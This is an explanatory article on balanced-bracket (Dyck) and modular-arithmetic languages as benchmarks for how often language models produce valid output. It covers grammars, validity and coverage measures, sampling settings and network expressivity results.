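# Balanced brackets and modular arithmetic as test languages for valid output from language models

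## What are bracket languages and modular-arithmetic languages?

Bracket languages and modular-arithmetic languages are artificial languages with short, fully known rules. A string of brackets is valid when every bracket has a partner of its own type and the pairs nest without crossing, as in `([])`. An arithmetic string is valid when it gives the correct remainder. For example, 4 + 3 = 2 is valid modulo 5 because 7 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 5. Researchers use these languages to test language models, the neural networks that write text one small unit at a time. People often want a model's output to follow exact rules, such as when it writes a data file or a program, and in these toy languages a few lines of code can check whether an output is valid. Chrupała and Alishahi (2019), in *Correlating neural and symbolic representations of language*, point out that synthetic languages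 also let the experimenter control the complexity of the strings and the statistics of the data.

### Strings, grammars and machines

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. A formal language is a set of strings over a fixed alphabet, defined by exact rules. The strings need not mean anything, since a language is determined only by which strings it contains. Since the set can be infinite, researchers usually describe it with a grammar, a finite list of rewriting rules.

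A grammar is context-free when each of its rules replaces a single placeholder, regardless of the symbols around it. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) uses binary palindromes as an example. Five rules generate all of them: P → ε, P → 0, P → 1, P → 0P0 and P → 1P1. Here ε is the empty string, and P is the placeholder, which cannot appear in a finished string. Generating the palindrome 0110 takes three steps: P → 0P0 → 01P10 → 0110.

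Languages also differ in the memory a machine needs to recognise them. A finite automaton has a fixed number of internal states. It changes state as it reads a string, and accepts or rejects the string based on the state it ends in. The languages that finite automata can recognise are called regular. Context-free languages in general also need a stack, where the machine can add a symbol to the top (a push) or remove the top symbol (a pop), but can't access the symbols below it.

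### Brackets

Dyck-k is the language of correctly nested brackets of k types, with no limit on nesting depth. Its alphabet has 2k symbols, an opening and a closing bracket for each type. For round and square brackets, *Formal Language Recognition by Hard Attention Transformers* (2022) gives a context-free grammar with four rules:

```
S → ε
S → (S)
S → [S]
S → SS
```

The two middle rules wrap a valid string in a matching pair of brackets, and the last rule joins two valid strings. The string `([])` follows from S → `(S)` → `([S])` → `([])`. The rules cannot produce `([)]`, because any rule that adds brackets adds both halves of a pair at once, with a complete valid string between them.

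Checking an existing string takes a different procedure. The checker reads from left to right and keeps a stack of the brackets that are still open. It pushes each opening bracket. At a closing bracket it looks at the top of the stack: if the type matches, it pops the top, and if the type differs or the stack is empty, it rejects the string. When the string ends, it accepts only if the stack is empty. Here is the procedure on two strings that contain the same four symbols, with the top of the stack at the right:

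| Step | Token of `([])` | Stack afterwards | Token of `([)]` | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | `(` | `(` | `(` |
| 2 | `[` | `( [` | `[` | `( [` |
| 3 | `]` | `(` | `)` | `( [` (top does not match: reject) |
| 4 | `)` | empty | `]` | (unread) |
| End | | empty: accept | | |

A checker that counts each bracket type separately accepts `([)]`, even though the brackets are incorrectly nested, because each type balances when the other is ignored. The language that such a checker recognises is called Shuffle-Dyck, and the survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) lists it as a separate test.

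With one bracket type (Dyck-1), a single counter that never drops below zero and ends at zero is enough to recognize a balanced string. *Memory-Augmented Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn Generalized Dyck Languages* (Suzgun, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2019) explains that Dyck-2 and above need a stack. Experimenters seldom have to go far beyond two types to test this kind of nesting. As *LSTM Networks Can Perform Dynamic Counting* (2019) notes, Dyck-n reduces to Dyck-2, although the strings become longer and more deeply nested. Dyck languages also underlie every context-free language, by a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger.

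No physical machine has an unlimited stack, and people don't seem to use one when they speak. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020) therefore introduced a bounded version of Dyck-k in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*. The depth after t symbols is the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets so far. Dyck-(k,m) consists of the Dyck-k strings whose depth never exceeds m. The depth of `([])` runs 1, 2, 1, 0, so the string belongs to Dyck-(2,2) but not to Dyck-(2,1).

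The bound on open brackets makes Dyck-(k,m) a regular language. With at most m open brackets of k types, only 1 + k + k² + … + kᵐ different stacks can occur, so a finite automaton can have one state for each. Dyck-(2,2) has seven possible stacks, but the automaton can be enormous for larger values of k and m. *Exploration of Fast-Slow Latent Recurrence for Train-Short, Test-Long Generalization* (2026) tests networks on Dyck-(30,5), which has about 25 million possible stacks.

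Notation varies between papers. Many use D with a subscript for the number of bracket types, and some use Dyck-(k,D) for the bounded language. In *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (2025), the subscript in Dyck_D is the length of the string.

### From grammar to generated string

A grammar defines which strings are valid, and a probabilistic grammar also sets how often each string appears in the training set by attaching a probability to each rule. For Dyck-2, *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) uses the rules S → `(S)S` and S → `[S]S` with probability 1/6 each, and S → ε with probability 2/3. These rules generate the same language as the four above and give each string exactly one derivation, so the probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of the rules used to derive it.

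*Closing Brackets with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Skachkova, Trost and colleagues, 2018) generates such strings from left to right. The generator starts with an opening bracket. At each later step, it opens another bracket of random type with probability p. Otherwise it closes the most recent open bracket, or stops if none is open. With p = 1/3, this procedure gives the same distribution over non-empty strings as the probabilistic grammar just described.

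The average string length is 2/(1 − 2p), which gives 6 symbols at p = 1/3 and 16 at p = 7/16, and grows without limit as p approaches 1/2. Skachkova and colleagues stopped at 7/16 because 16 symbols is roughly the length of a natural sentence. The value of p determines how often long, deeply nested strings appear in training, even though the language stays the same.

An autoregressive language model also works from left to right. Its unit is the token, which in these experiments is usually one bracket, digit or operator. As Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, describe it, the model takes the beginning of a string as input and outputs a probability for every possible next token. To generate, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the string and feeds the longer string back in. The loop runs until the draw produces a special end token.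 Li, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Transformer with Stack Attention*, write the probability of a whole string w₁…w_T as a product:

p(w₁…w_T) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(w_T | w₁…w_{T−1}) · p(end | w₁…w_T)

The last factor matters as much as the others, because a model that stops too early leaves brackets open.

The left-to-right generator with p = 1/3 produces `([])` with probability 2/81, or about 2.5 percent. The opening `(` has probability 1/2, since the first token must be an opening bracket of one of two types. The `[` has probability 1/3 · 1/2 = 1/6. Then `]`, `)` and the end token each have probability 2/3. A language model that had learned this distribution perfectly would assign these same probabilities.

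It would also have to give the wrong closer `)` after `([` a probability of exactly zero, which standard models cannot do because their final operation, the softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities greater than zero. Hewitt and colleagues point out that any model of this kind therefore puts some probability on every string over its alphabet, valid or not. Since invalid output is always possible in principle, the practical question is how often it occurs.

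The experiments often use recurrent networks and transformers, neither of which has a built-in stack. A recurrent network reads one token at a time and updates a state of fixed size. The LSTM is a widely used variant with gates that control what the state keeps and drops. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, keeps representations of all the tokens and combines them through attention, a weighted average over positions.

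### Remainders

Two whole numbers are congruent modulo p if they differ by a multiple of p. Papers use the phrase "modular arithmetic" for three different kinds of string.

The simplest kind of modular-arithmetic language consists of strings of digits whose sum must have a required remainder. Suppose the digits run from 0 to 4 and the sum must be 0 modulo 5. A checker needs to store only the remainder so far. On the string 3 4 1 2, the remainder is 3, then 2, then 3, then 0, so the checker accepts. Five states are enough for strings of any length, so the language is regular.

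With bits and p = 2 this becomes parity, the set of bit strings with an even number of 1s, which *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (2019) describes as a language that a two-state automaton can recognize. Some papers use the odd strings instead, which are equally difficult. Delétang and colleagues use a variant with five positions on a circle. Each token means stay, step forward or step back, and the network must report the final position. They also use bracket-free sums and products such as 1 + 2 − 4, which equals 4 modulo 5. A finite automaton can handle these as well, because it never has to keep track of more than a fixed number of remainders.

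Another common form is a single equation, a + b = c modulo a prime p. In the datasets of *Grokking* (2022), p is 97 and every equation has five tokens: the first number, the operation, the second number, an equals sign and the result. Each number is one token, so the network's input has no separate digits and there is nothing to carry. Addition gives 97 × 97 = 9,409 true equations. The experimenter trains the network on a random fraction of them and tests it on the rest.

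*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) still uses this format. The network receives the first four tokens and must supply the fifth, with half of the possible equations held back for the test. This language is finite, so a lookup table could recognise it. The experiments test whether a network fills in entries of that table it has never seen.

**Nested expressions.** The most demanding form allows brackets inside the arithmetic. An example from Delétang and colleagues is −(1−2)·(4−3·(−2)), which equals 0 modulo 5. A finite automaton can no longer evaluate every expression, because brackets can be nested to any depth. The machine needs a stack to store the unfinished result at each opening bracket and retrieve it at the matching closing bracket.

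Li and colleagues give the smaller example (1+2)·3. The expression in brackets equals 3, multiplying by 3 gives 9, and 9 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5, so "(1+2)·3 = 4 mod 5" is true. The equation "(1+2)·3 = 3 mod 5" is false, but it is well formed because its brackets match, every operator has a number or a bracketed expression on both sides, and the result is a permitted digit.

Whether that string is valid depends on the chosen language. The well-formed equations form one language, and the true equations are a subset of it. Chrupała and Alishahi separate syntax from value in their grammar for nested sums modulo 10 by pairing each syntactic rule with a rule for computing the value, so that ((6+2)−(3+7)) evaluates to 8. For every well-formed left-hand side modulo 5, exactly one of the five possible results is correct, so a model that always produced well-formed equations but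 picked the last digit at random would write true equations one time in five.

### Open brackets and running remainders

To continue a bracket string correctly, a writer needs only the list of open brackets, in order. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (Sennhauser and Berwick, 2018) gives the example `{[{}][`, where only the first and last symbols can affect what may follow because the brackets between them are already closed. Most of the string can safely be forgotten, though the list may be long and the partner of the next closing bracket may be far back.

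Most bracket errors can also be detected where they occur. A wrong closing bracket fails to match the top of the stack, and nothing added later can make the string valid. Until that bracket, the string was a viable prefix, meaning it could still be completed to a valid string. The exception is an opening bracket that is never closed, which becomes an error only when the string ends.

With digit sums, by contrast, every prefix is viable because one suitable final digit can repair any sum, so no token before the end is wrong in itself. The only memory required is the current remainder, one of p values, but any token can change it. In a parity string of 100 bits, flipping any one bit makes a valid string invalid or an invalid string valid. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, consider the majority task, which asks whether most bits are 1. For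 a random string of n bits, the average number of single-bit flips that change the majority answer grows only like the square root of n, while for parity it is n. A network that overlooks one bit will often still get majority right, but it will get parity wrong whenever that bit is a 1.

The amount of memory a language requires is thus a poor guide to the kind of rule involved. An automaton for Dyck-(30,5) has millions of states and one for parity has two, yet theorists place the bracket language in the simpler class, the star-free languages, which are the regular languages that need no counting in cycles. *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* classifies every depth-bounded Dyck language as star-free. Parity is not star-free, and *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) identifies modular counting as the defining trait of the regular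 languages outside the class. Nested modular expressions require both a stack of interrupted calculations and a remainder that nearly every token updates.

### A short history

Researchers have tested neural networks on formal languages since at least 1989, according to the literature review in *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026). Brackets became a standard test around 2018, when Skachkova and colleagues and Sennhauser and Berwick separately trained recurrent networks to predict closing brackets. Skachkova's group reported nearly perfect scores for LSTMs, but Sennhauser and Berwick found that theirs generalized poorly to distances and depths left out of training. A year later, Suzgun and colleagues gave recurrent networks an external memory and taught them Dyck languages with up to six bracket types. Researchers had meanwhile turned to transformers, first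 in theory and then, with *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages* (2020), in experiments that included parity and other periodic languages. In 2022, Delétang and colleagues trained 20,910 models on 15 tasks, including modular arithmetic, and released the tasks as a public benchmark. Designers of new architectures still use such tasks. *Improved state mixing in higher-order and block diagonal linear recurrent networks* (2026) reports results on parity and on modular arithmetic with and without brackets. In October 2026, Altabaa and colleagues tested small transformers trained from scratch and five pretrained large language models on Dyck-1, Dyck-2 and parity.

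## Why use an exact membership test, and how is validity measured with it?

A membership test is a program that decides, without error, whether a complete string belongs to a language. The stack procedure for brackets and the running remainder for digit sums are membership tests. Few everyday tasks have one. Two graders can disagree about the same essay, and a faulty program can pass all its unit tests because they cover a limited number of inputs. Even a formatting rule can have doubtful cases. In *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models*, Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues (2018) discuss machine-written Wikipedia markup that linked to pages called "Vatican Oriolean Diet" and "Style Mark Romanians". They couldn't tell whether such pages existed without checking, and whether a link to a missing page counts as an error depends on the application.

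Natural training data also cause problems. In *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*, Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) point out that when a model trains on Wikipedia, it is unclear exactly which probability distribution it should match. Skills in a natural corpus also overlap. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* gives the example of a new programming language with Python-like syntax, which a model may learn from very little data because it has already seen so much Python.

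### What artificial languages supply

With an artificial language, the experimenter writes the generator and so knows the probability of every string. The experimenter can also easily generate new test strings and adjust the difficulty. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) considered a grammar derived from English text too easy because its sentences averaged 28 tokens and a transformer with about 100,000 parameters could learn it. They wrote grammars with strings hundreds of symbols long. One of these grammars probably generates more than 10⁸⁰ strings, so a newly drawn 50-symbol prefix almost certainly did not appear in training.

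Borenstein and colleagues varied the difficulty on a larger scale. They generated 2,100 random probabilistic automata and trained about 15,000 recurrent networks and 15,000 transformers on strings sampled from them. Expected string length was among the strongest predictors of how much a trained model differed from its automaton.

Knowing the training data isn't enough to identify what caused a result. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* describes an automaton with two branches, one for strings of a's and one for a version of parity. Raising the probability of the parity branch puts more parity strings in the training set, but it also changes the average string length, and either change could affect the parity score. The paper introduces a sampling method that fixes exactly how often a chosen transition occurs, whatever the automaton's probabilities. In a large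 set of random automata, the ordinary correlation between frequency and performance had the opposite sign from the effect measured with this method.

### Validity rate and coverage

Let L be the language, p the true distribution over its strings, and q the model's distribution. The validity rate is the probability that a string sampled from the model belongs to the language:

V(q) = Σ q(x), summed over all x in L

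To estimate it, an experimenter samples strings from the model, runs the membership test on each and counts the share that pass.

A model can have a high validity rate without having learned the language. A model that only outputs `()` has V = 1. So does a program that returns random strings from an error-free training set, which Hanneke and colleagues call overfitting rather than learning. They pair validity with coverage, which is how much of the language, or of the true distribution over it, the model can produce. Their coverage score is an average loss over strings drawn from p. The loss on a string x can be log 1/q(x), capped so that a string with q(x) = 0 doesn't make the average infinite.

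For example, the left-to-right Dyck-2 generator from the previous section, which opens another bracket with probability 1/3, produces `()` with probability 2/9, so a model that outputs only `()` misses 7/9 of the distribution.

The usual measure of how far q is from p is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *Unraveling Syntax* (Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio, 2025) explains that a language model's expected training loss equals this divergence plus the entropy of p, which no model can reduce. In the example generator, the first bracket has two equally likely types, which contributes log 2, or 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), to the entropy. A string then needs six more draws on average, counting the end token, and each draw has options with probabilities 1/6,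 1/6 and 2/3. Each of these adds 0.87 nats, so the total entropy is about 5.90 nats. A model with an average loss of 6.00 nats per string therefore has a divergence of about 0.10.

The divergence also limits how much invalid output a model can produce. *PCFG vs LLM*, an undated research note, derives the relationship for a p that generates only valid strings. Take the model's distribution, discard the invalid strings and rescale the rest so that they sum to 1. Call the result q restricted to L, or q_L for short. Every valid string then satisfies q(x) = V(q) · q_L(x). Substituting this into the definition gives:

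KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log [p(x) / (V(q) · q_L(x))] = KL(p‖q_L) − log V(q)

The V(q) term comes out of the sum because the probabilities in p add up to 1. Since KL(p‖q_L) cannot be negative, −log V(q) is at most KL(p‖q), and so:

V(q) ≥ exp(−KL(p‖q))

The model with a divergence of 0.10 nats must therefore produce valid strings at least 90 percent of the time. An experimenter can't determine the exact rate from the loss, because some or all of the 0.10 may come from wrong relative frequencies among valid strings rather than from invalid strings. Separating these two errors requires the membership test.

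High validity does not bound the divergence. A model that outputs only `()` has perfect validity but infinite divergence, because it gives zero probability to other strings that p generates. A softmax model cannot assign exactly zero probability, but it can still have validity close to 1 and an arbitrarily large divergence.

The bound applies to whole strings, but papers often report divergence per symbol. On one of the hardest grammars in Allen-Zhu and Li's main set, a standard GPT-2 design had a divergence of 0.00455 per symbol, and a version with relative position information had 0.00043. Over a string of 350 symbols, the totals are about 1.6 and 0.15 nats, assuming natural logarithms. The bound guarantees that at least about 20 percent of the standard design's strings are valid, and about 86 percent of the other's, though the actual rates may be much higher.

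### Small errors compound

Suppose that at each token a model has probability ε of making a mistake that no later token can repair, such as a wrong closing bracket. The probability that a string of n tokens contains no such mistake is (1 − ε)ⁿ. A model that avoids these mistakes on 99.9 percent of tokens would therefore complete only about 61 percent of 500-token strings without one (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). To reach 99 percent at that length, it could make only about one such mistake per 50,000 tokens.

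Errors in a running remainder can cancel out. Suppose a model miscounts each bit of a parity string with probability 0.1 percent, then picks the last bit to give the sum the required parity. The string is invalid only if the number of miscounts is odd, so about 68 percent of 500-bit strings are valid. As the strings get longer, the rate approaches 50 percent rather than zero.

A model's error rate is not constant, since the model may fail far more often after some prefixes than others. Still, Borenstein and colleagues expect errors to accumulate with length in any network that only approximates an automaton.

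### Comparing the measures

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, complained that earlier studies used different success criteria and tested only a little beyond the training range. Researchers have used at least five main measures:

| Measure | Procedure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of free samples | The model writes whole strings and the membership test checks them | Difficult prefixes may rarely come up |
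| Completion accuracy | The experimenter supplies prefixes and the model finishes them | The score depends on the choice of prefixes |
| Legal next tokens | At every step, the model must identify all tokens that could come next | It ignores how likely each token should be |
| Exhaustive enumeration | The experimenter computes the model's probability for every valid string up to some length | It is practical only for short strings |
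| Distance from the true distribution | The experimenter subtracts the entropy of p from the model's average loss | It does not separate invalid output from wrong frequencies |

**Free generation and completion.** In free generation, the model writes its own prefixes, so it can score well by rarely writing ones it would fail to complete correctly. If a model goes more than ten brackets deep in one of every 1,000 samples, gets half of those samples wrong and makes no other errors, its validity rate is 99.95 percent. But its completion accuracy may be only 50 percent when the experimenter supplies prefixes that are already that deep.

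*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* reports a gap of this kind. The model trained on 32-symbol Dyck strings in which about 20 percent of the brackets were square, and it reached 100 percent accuracy on validation strings from the same distribution. The experimenters then gave it 10,000 prefixes of 25 to 31 symbols from a generator that chose square brackets 80 percent of the time. Under ordinary sampling, it completed about 462 of them incorrectly. A low KL(p‖q) would be weak evidence against such errors, because the divergence gives very little weight to prefixes that are rare under p and none to those that p never produces.

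A model may also correctly complete a string that it would almost never generate from scratch. *PCFG vs LLM* considers a network trained on strings of n a's followed by n b's, with n = 5 left out. The note predicts that, after long training, the network should almost never write `aaaaabbbbb` on its own but would still correctly finish `aaaaabb` with `bbb`. This is a hypothesis, and the note reports no experiment.

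After the prefix `([` in Dyck-2, the legal next tokens are `(`, `[` and `]`. A token is legal if some valid string begins with the prefix followed by that token, and the end token is legal if the prefix is a valid string. Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020), in *On the Practical Ability of Recurrent Neural Networks to Recognize Hierarchical Languages*, trained networks to predict separately whether each token was legal, and counted a string as correct only if the predicted set of legal tokens was exactly right at every step.

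This is a strict test for brackets, because the set shows which bracket is on top of the stack. It is much less informative for digit sums, because every digit is legal at every position and only whether the end token is legal depends on the remainder.

A more common measure is next-token accuracy, the share of positions where the model's top choice matches the actual next token. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* notes that a model can reach 100 percent on this measure with the wrong probabilities, while a perfect model can guess wrong where the grammar allows more than one next token. In the example generator, the most likely move after the first bracket is always to close a bracket or stop, with probability 2/3, so even a perfect model would be right on only two thirds of those tokens.

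An experimenter can list every Dyck-2 string up to length 10, since there are only 1,619, counting the empty one. Computing the model's probability for each one, without sampling error, shows which valid strings the model gives almost no probability. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* uses exhaustive test sets because random samples can miss rare strings that a model handles badly. In one experiment, a Dyck-2 network trained with a standard penalty on large weights had a loss 5.9 percent below the theoretical optimum on its training sample, a sign of overfitting. Its loss on the exhaustive test set was 21.3 percent above the optimum.

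But the number of strings grows quickly, with more than 17 million at length 20 alone. Short strings may also leave out much of the distribution. Strings up to length 10 make up 87 percent of the example generator's output, but only 68 percent if the probability of opening another bracket rises from 1/3 to 7/16.

*Nondeterministic Stacks in Neural Networks* (2023) prefers measuring a model's distance from the true distribution to measuring its accuracy, because the distance takes the actual probabilities into account and gives partial credit for the parts of a string that the model predicts well. Schulz and colleagues proved that this divergence for a whole grammar is a sum of contributions from its subgrammars, the smaller grammars nested inside it, so an experimenter can see which construction accounts for most of the excess loss.

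### Is recognition a good substitute?

Many experiments instead test recognition, in which a network classifies a given string as valid or invalid. *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages* (Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues, 2024) argues that because formal language theory is about machines that accept or reject strings, experiments meant to test its claims should train networks to do the same. Borenstein and colleagues object that a language model is a probability distribution while a formal language is a set, and that accuracy measures "shoehorn" the model into being a classifier.

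No positive probability threshold can accept every valid string, because Dyck-2 is infinite and only finitely many strings can exceed any such threshold. For example, at most 1,000 strings can have a probability above 0.001, since probabilities sum to 1. A perfect model of the example generator gives each valid string of 40 brackets a probability of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹. If an otherwise excellent model gave the invalid string `([)]` a probability of one in a billion, it would rank that string far above any valid string of 40 brackets.

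For a finite set of strings, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a link between the two tasks. Their classification test draws half its examples from p and half uniformly from the set E of invalid strings. The model accepts a string if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of invalid strings. Then:

1 − V(q) ≥ 2 · (misclassification rate) − |L|/|E| − δ

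Here δ, the difference between the total probabilities that q and p give to the accepted strings, is small for a well-calibrated model. Dyck-2 has 1,344 valid strings of ten brackets and more than a million invalid ones, so |L|/|E| is only about 0.001. A well-calibrated model that classifies these strings badly must therefore also generate invalid ones.

Good classification doesn't guarantee good generation, however. Suppose a model spreads 99.8 percent of its probability evenly over the invalid ten-bracket strings and 0.2 percent evenly over the valid ones. Each invalid string falls just below the threshold and each valid one lies above it, so the model classifies every string correctly. Yet only 0.2 percent of its output is valid. Such a model would be very badly calibrated, but it shows that a recognition score can't be used as a validity rate.

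Recognition also requires negative examples, which are hard to choose without giving the classifier shortcuts. Three quarters of random strings of Dyck-2 brackets either start with a closing bracket or end with an opening one, so a classifier can reject most of them without tracking any nesting. Butoi and colleagues generate half of their negative candidates at random and the other half by making a few random edits to valid strings, then use the membership test to remove any that happen to be valid. Their transformer struggled most on strings only one or two edits away from being valid, even though it had trained on many of them. Its score therefore depends heavily on how many such strings the test set contains.

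Butoi and colleagues also tried training networks on language modelling and recognition together, but the extra objective did not reliably improve recognition. To measure how often a model's output is valid, it makes more sense to test the output directly. Recognition scores are more useful for checking theorems about what networks can compute.

### Choices that change the score

**Temperature.** A sampling program can divide the model's raw scores by a number called the temperature before applying the softmax. Allen-Zhu and Li used a temperature of 1, which leaves the learned distribution unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely tokens. At temperature 0.5, a perfect model of the example generator would open another bracket with probability 1/9 instead of 1/3, and the average length would fall from 6 to about 2.6. An imperfect model may then score better partly because it is writing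 easier strings. As the temperature approaches zero, even the perfect model writes only `()` and `[]`.

Higher temperatures can make output much worse. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* also had a code model write tests for a simple Python function, using a learned checker to help it correct mistakes. In one comparison, the share of requested tests that were both correct and distinct fell from 64 to 44 percent when the temperature was raised from 1.0 to 1.2.

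**Nucleus sampling** keeps only the most likely tokens, just enough for their combined probability to reach a chosen threshold. This removes many unlikely mistakes. In the Dyck experiment with 10,000 unusual prefixes, a threshold of 0.9 cut errors from about 462 to 240. The model was the same in both cases, so a reported validity rate is hard to interpret without the sampling settings. A low threshold also reduces coverage. At 0.6, the perfect model of the example generator would again produce only `()` and `[]`.

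**Length caps.** Programs usually stop a model after a maximum number of tokens. If the cap is ten brackets and unfinished strings count as invalid, a perfect model of the example generator scores only 87 percent. Excluding unfinished strings creates a different bias, because it removes the long strings, which have the most chances for error. To limit distortion from truncation, Borenstein and colleagues discarded the half of their random automata with the longest expected strings.

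A model's valid strings may be copied from its training data. Some repetition is unavoidable, since `()` and `[]` make up 4/9 of the example generator's output. For longer strings, an experimenter can count how many valid samples are absent from the training set. Allen-Zhu and Li also estimated diversity from how rarely samples repeated. If a model chooses evenly among M strings, repeats become likely after roughly √M samples, so a large sample without repeats implies a much larger set of possible outputs. They concluded that their models had not simply memorized a small set of patterns.

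Finding no invalid strings in a test only puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is e, the probability of seeing no errors in n independently sampled strings is (1 − e)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when e is about 3/n. So 1,000 valid strings in a row show, with 95 percent confidence, that the error rate is below about 0.3 percent. Hanneke and colleagues give the general rule that the number of checks needed is proportional to (1/e) log(1/δ), where δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. Showing with the same 95 percent confidence that fewer than one string in a million is invalid would take about three million strings without an error, and the result would hold only for the prompts and sampling settings used in the test.

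## Can the common network architectures represent these rules?

An architecture fixes how the parts of a network connect, and training sets the weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. A trained network can break a rule either because no setting of the weights would make it follow the rule or because training didn't find a setting that would. Theorists call the first a problem of expressivity and the second a problem of learnability.

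Most expressivity theorems are about whether one network of fixed size can handle strings of every length. For a single length the question is almost trivial, since a large enough network could store a table of answers. The results also depend on how precisely the network stores its numbers. *The Unreasonable Syntactic Expressivity of RNNs*, a walk-through of the 2020 paper by Hewitt and colleagues, explains that a recurrent network can perform any computation if each unit holds unlimited bits and the network can keep running after the input ends. If the bits per unit grow only with the logarithm of the input length, and the network takes one step per symbol, it cannot implement a general stack.

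### A stack inside a recurrent network

Hewitt and colleagues allowed even less, only a fixed number of bits per unit, however long the string. Such a network has finitely many states, so it cannot represent Dyck-k with unlimited depth. Dyck-(k,m) is regular, so a known method for turning any finite automaton into a recurrent network applies, but the resulting network would need about kᵐ⁺¹ hidden units. Hewitt and colleagues showed that a number proportional to m log k is enough.

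A simple recurrent network updates its hidden state h at each token x by the rule

h_t = σ(W h_{t−1} + U x_t + b)

where W, U and b are weights and σ turns large negative values into zero. The construction stores a stack in h as follows:

1. Divide the hidden state into m slots, each with room for one bracket, and keep the top of the stack in slot 1.
2. To push, shift every slot's contents one place away from slot 1 and write the new bracket into slot 1. To pop, shift everything one place back, which overwrites the top. Each shift is a multiplication by a fixed matrix.
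3. The network has only one matrix W, while pushing and popping need different ones. So reserve space for two copies of the stack, a push copy and a pop copy, and keep one of them empty at all times. W reads whichever copy is full, then writes the pushed version into one and the popped version into the other.
4. Let U x_t cancel the unwanted version. An opening bracket adds a large negative number to the pop copy, a closing bracket adds one to the push copy, and σ turns the affected copy into zeros.

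On the string `([])`, the two copies hold the following:

| Token | Push copy (slot 1, slot 2) | Pop copy (slot 1, slot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(`, empty | empty, empty |
| `[` | `[`, `(` | empty, empty |
| `]` | empty, empty | `(`, empty |
| `)` | empty, empty | empty, empty |

With one unit per bracket type, each slot would take k units. A binary code needs only about log₂ k, but the output layer reads the top of the stack through weighted sums, which can't always distinguish binary codes. If the top is 0001, weights of 1111 give the same sum as weights of 0001. The construction fixes this by appending each code's negation, so that 0001 becomes 0001 1110. The overlap between two extended codes then equals the number of bits on which the original codes agree, so it is highest only when the codes are identical.

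A simple recurrent network needs 6m⌈log₂ k⌉ − 2m hidden units in total. An LSTM needs half as many because its gates make the second copy of the stack unnecessary. The LSTM sends each opening bracket to every slot, but the input gate opens only at the next free one. A closing bracket makes the forget gate clear the top slot. For Dyck-(30,5), which has 25 million possible stacks, the formulas give 140 units for the simple network and 70 for the LSTM.

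No method can do better by more than a constant factor. There are kᵐ different strings of m opening brackets, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so the memory must be in a different state after each one. A memory of d units with p bits each has 2^(dp) states. Hence 2^(dp) ≥ kᵐ, which means d ≥ (m log₂ k)/p. This bound holds however the method computes, because the argument assumes only a limit on how much it can store.

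A softmax never gives an illegal token zero probability, so Hewitt and colleagues say that a network generates a language if, for some threshold, every token of a valid string has at least that probability and every invalid string contains a token below it. They prove only that suitable weights exist, but LSTMs of the prescribed sizes also learned the task to within an error of 10⁻⁴, given enough training strings.

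### Finding the matching bracket by attention

A transformer has no running state to update, so it must find matching brackets through attention. Theorists often simplify this to hard attention, in which each attention head (one of several attention operations that run in parallel) copies information from only the highest-scoring position. Michael Hahn proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that no hard-attention transformer can recognize even Dyck-1 at every length.

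Real transformers use soft attention, which takes a weighted average over tokens. If the attention scores stay within fixed limits, each of n tokens gets a weight of roughly 1/n, so changing one token in a long input barely changes the average. Hahn showed that a soft-attention network whose output changes only at a bounded rate cannot perfectly match a distribution over Dyck-k.

A limit on depth removes both obstacles. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) gives two constructions for Dyck-(k,m). One recognizes the language with hard attention and m + 1 layers. In each layer, every unmatched token attends to the nearest unmatched token on either side. An opening bracket and a closing bracket of the same type become matched, and a pair of different types raises an error. On `([])`, the first layer matches the square brackets and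 the second matches the round ones. On `([)]`, the first layer finds `[` next to `)` and raises an error. To find the nearest unmatched token on the left, the layer gives each earlier position i a score of i/n, minus 1 if that position is already matched, and hard attention selects the position with the highest score.

The other construction generates the language with soft attention and only two layers. The first layer averages over all tokens so far to compute the depth at each position. The second uses the depths to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which determines the one legal closing bracket. If no bracket is open, the second layer has nothing to find. *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020) found that, in small trained networks, a special start symbol can represent the empty stack.

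The two-layer network stores only about log k numbers per token, without the factor m that a recurrent network needs. But it keeps every token in memory, its running time grows with the square of the length, and its numbers need about log n bits of precision. Yao and colleagues proved that hard attention needs this precision even at depth 2, because with fewer bits a vector of fixed size cannot give n positions different labels. This requirement is small in practice, since 20 bits can label a million positions.

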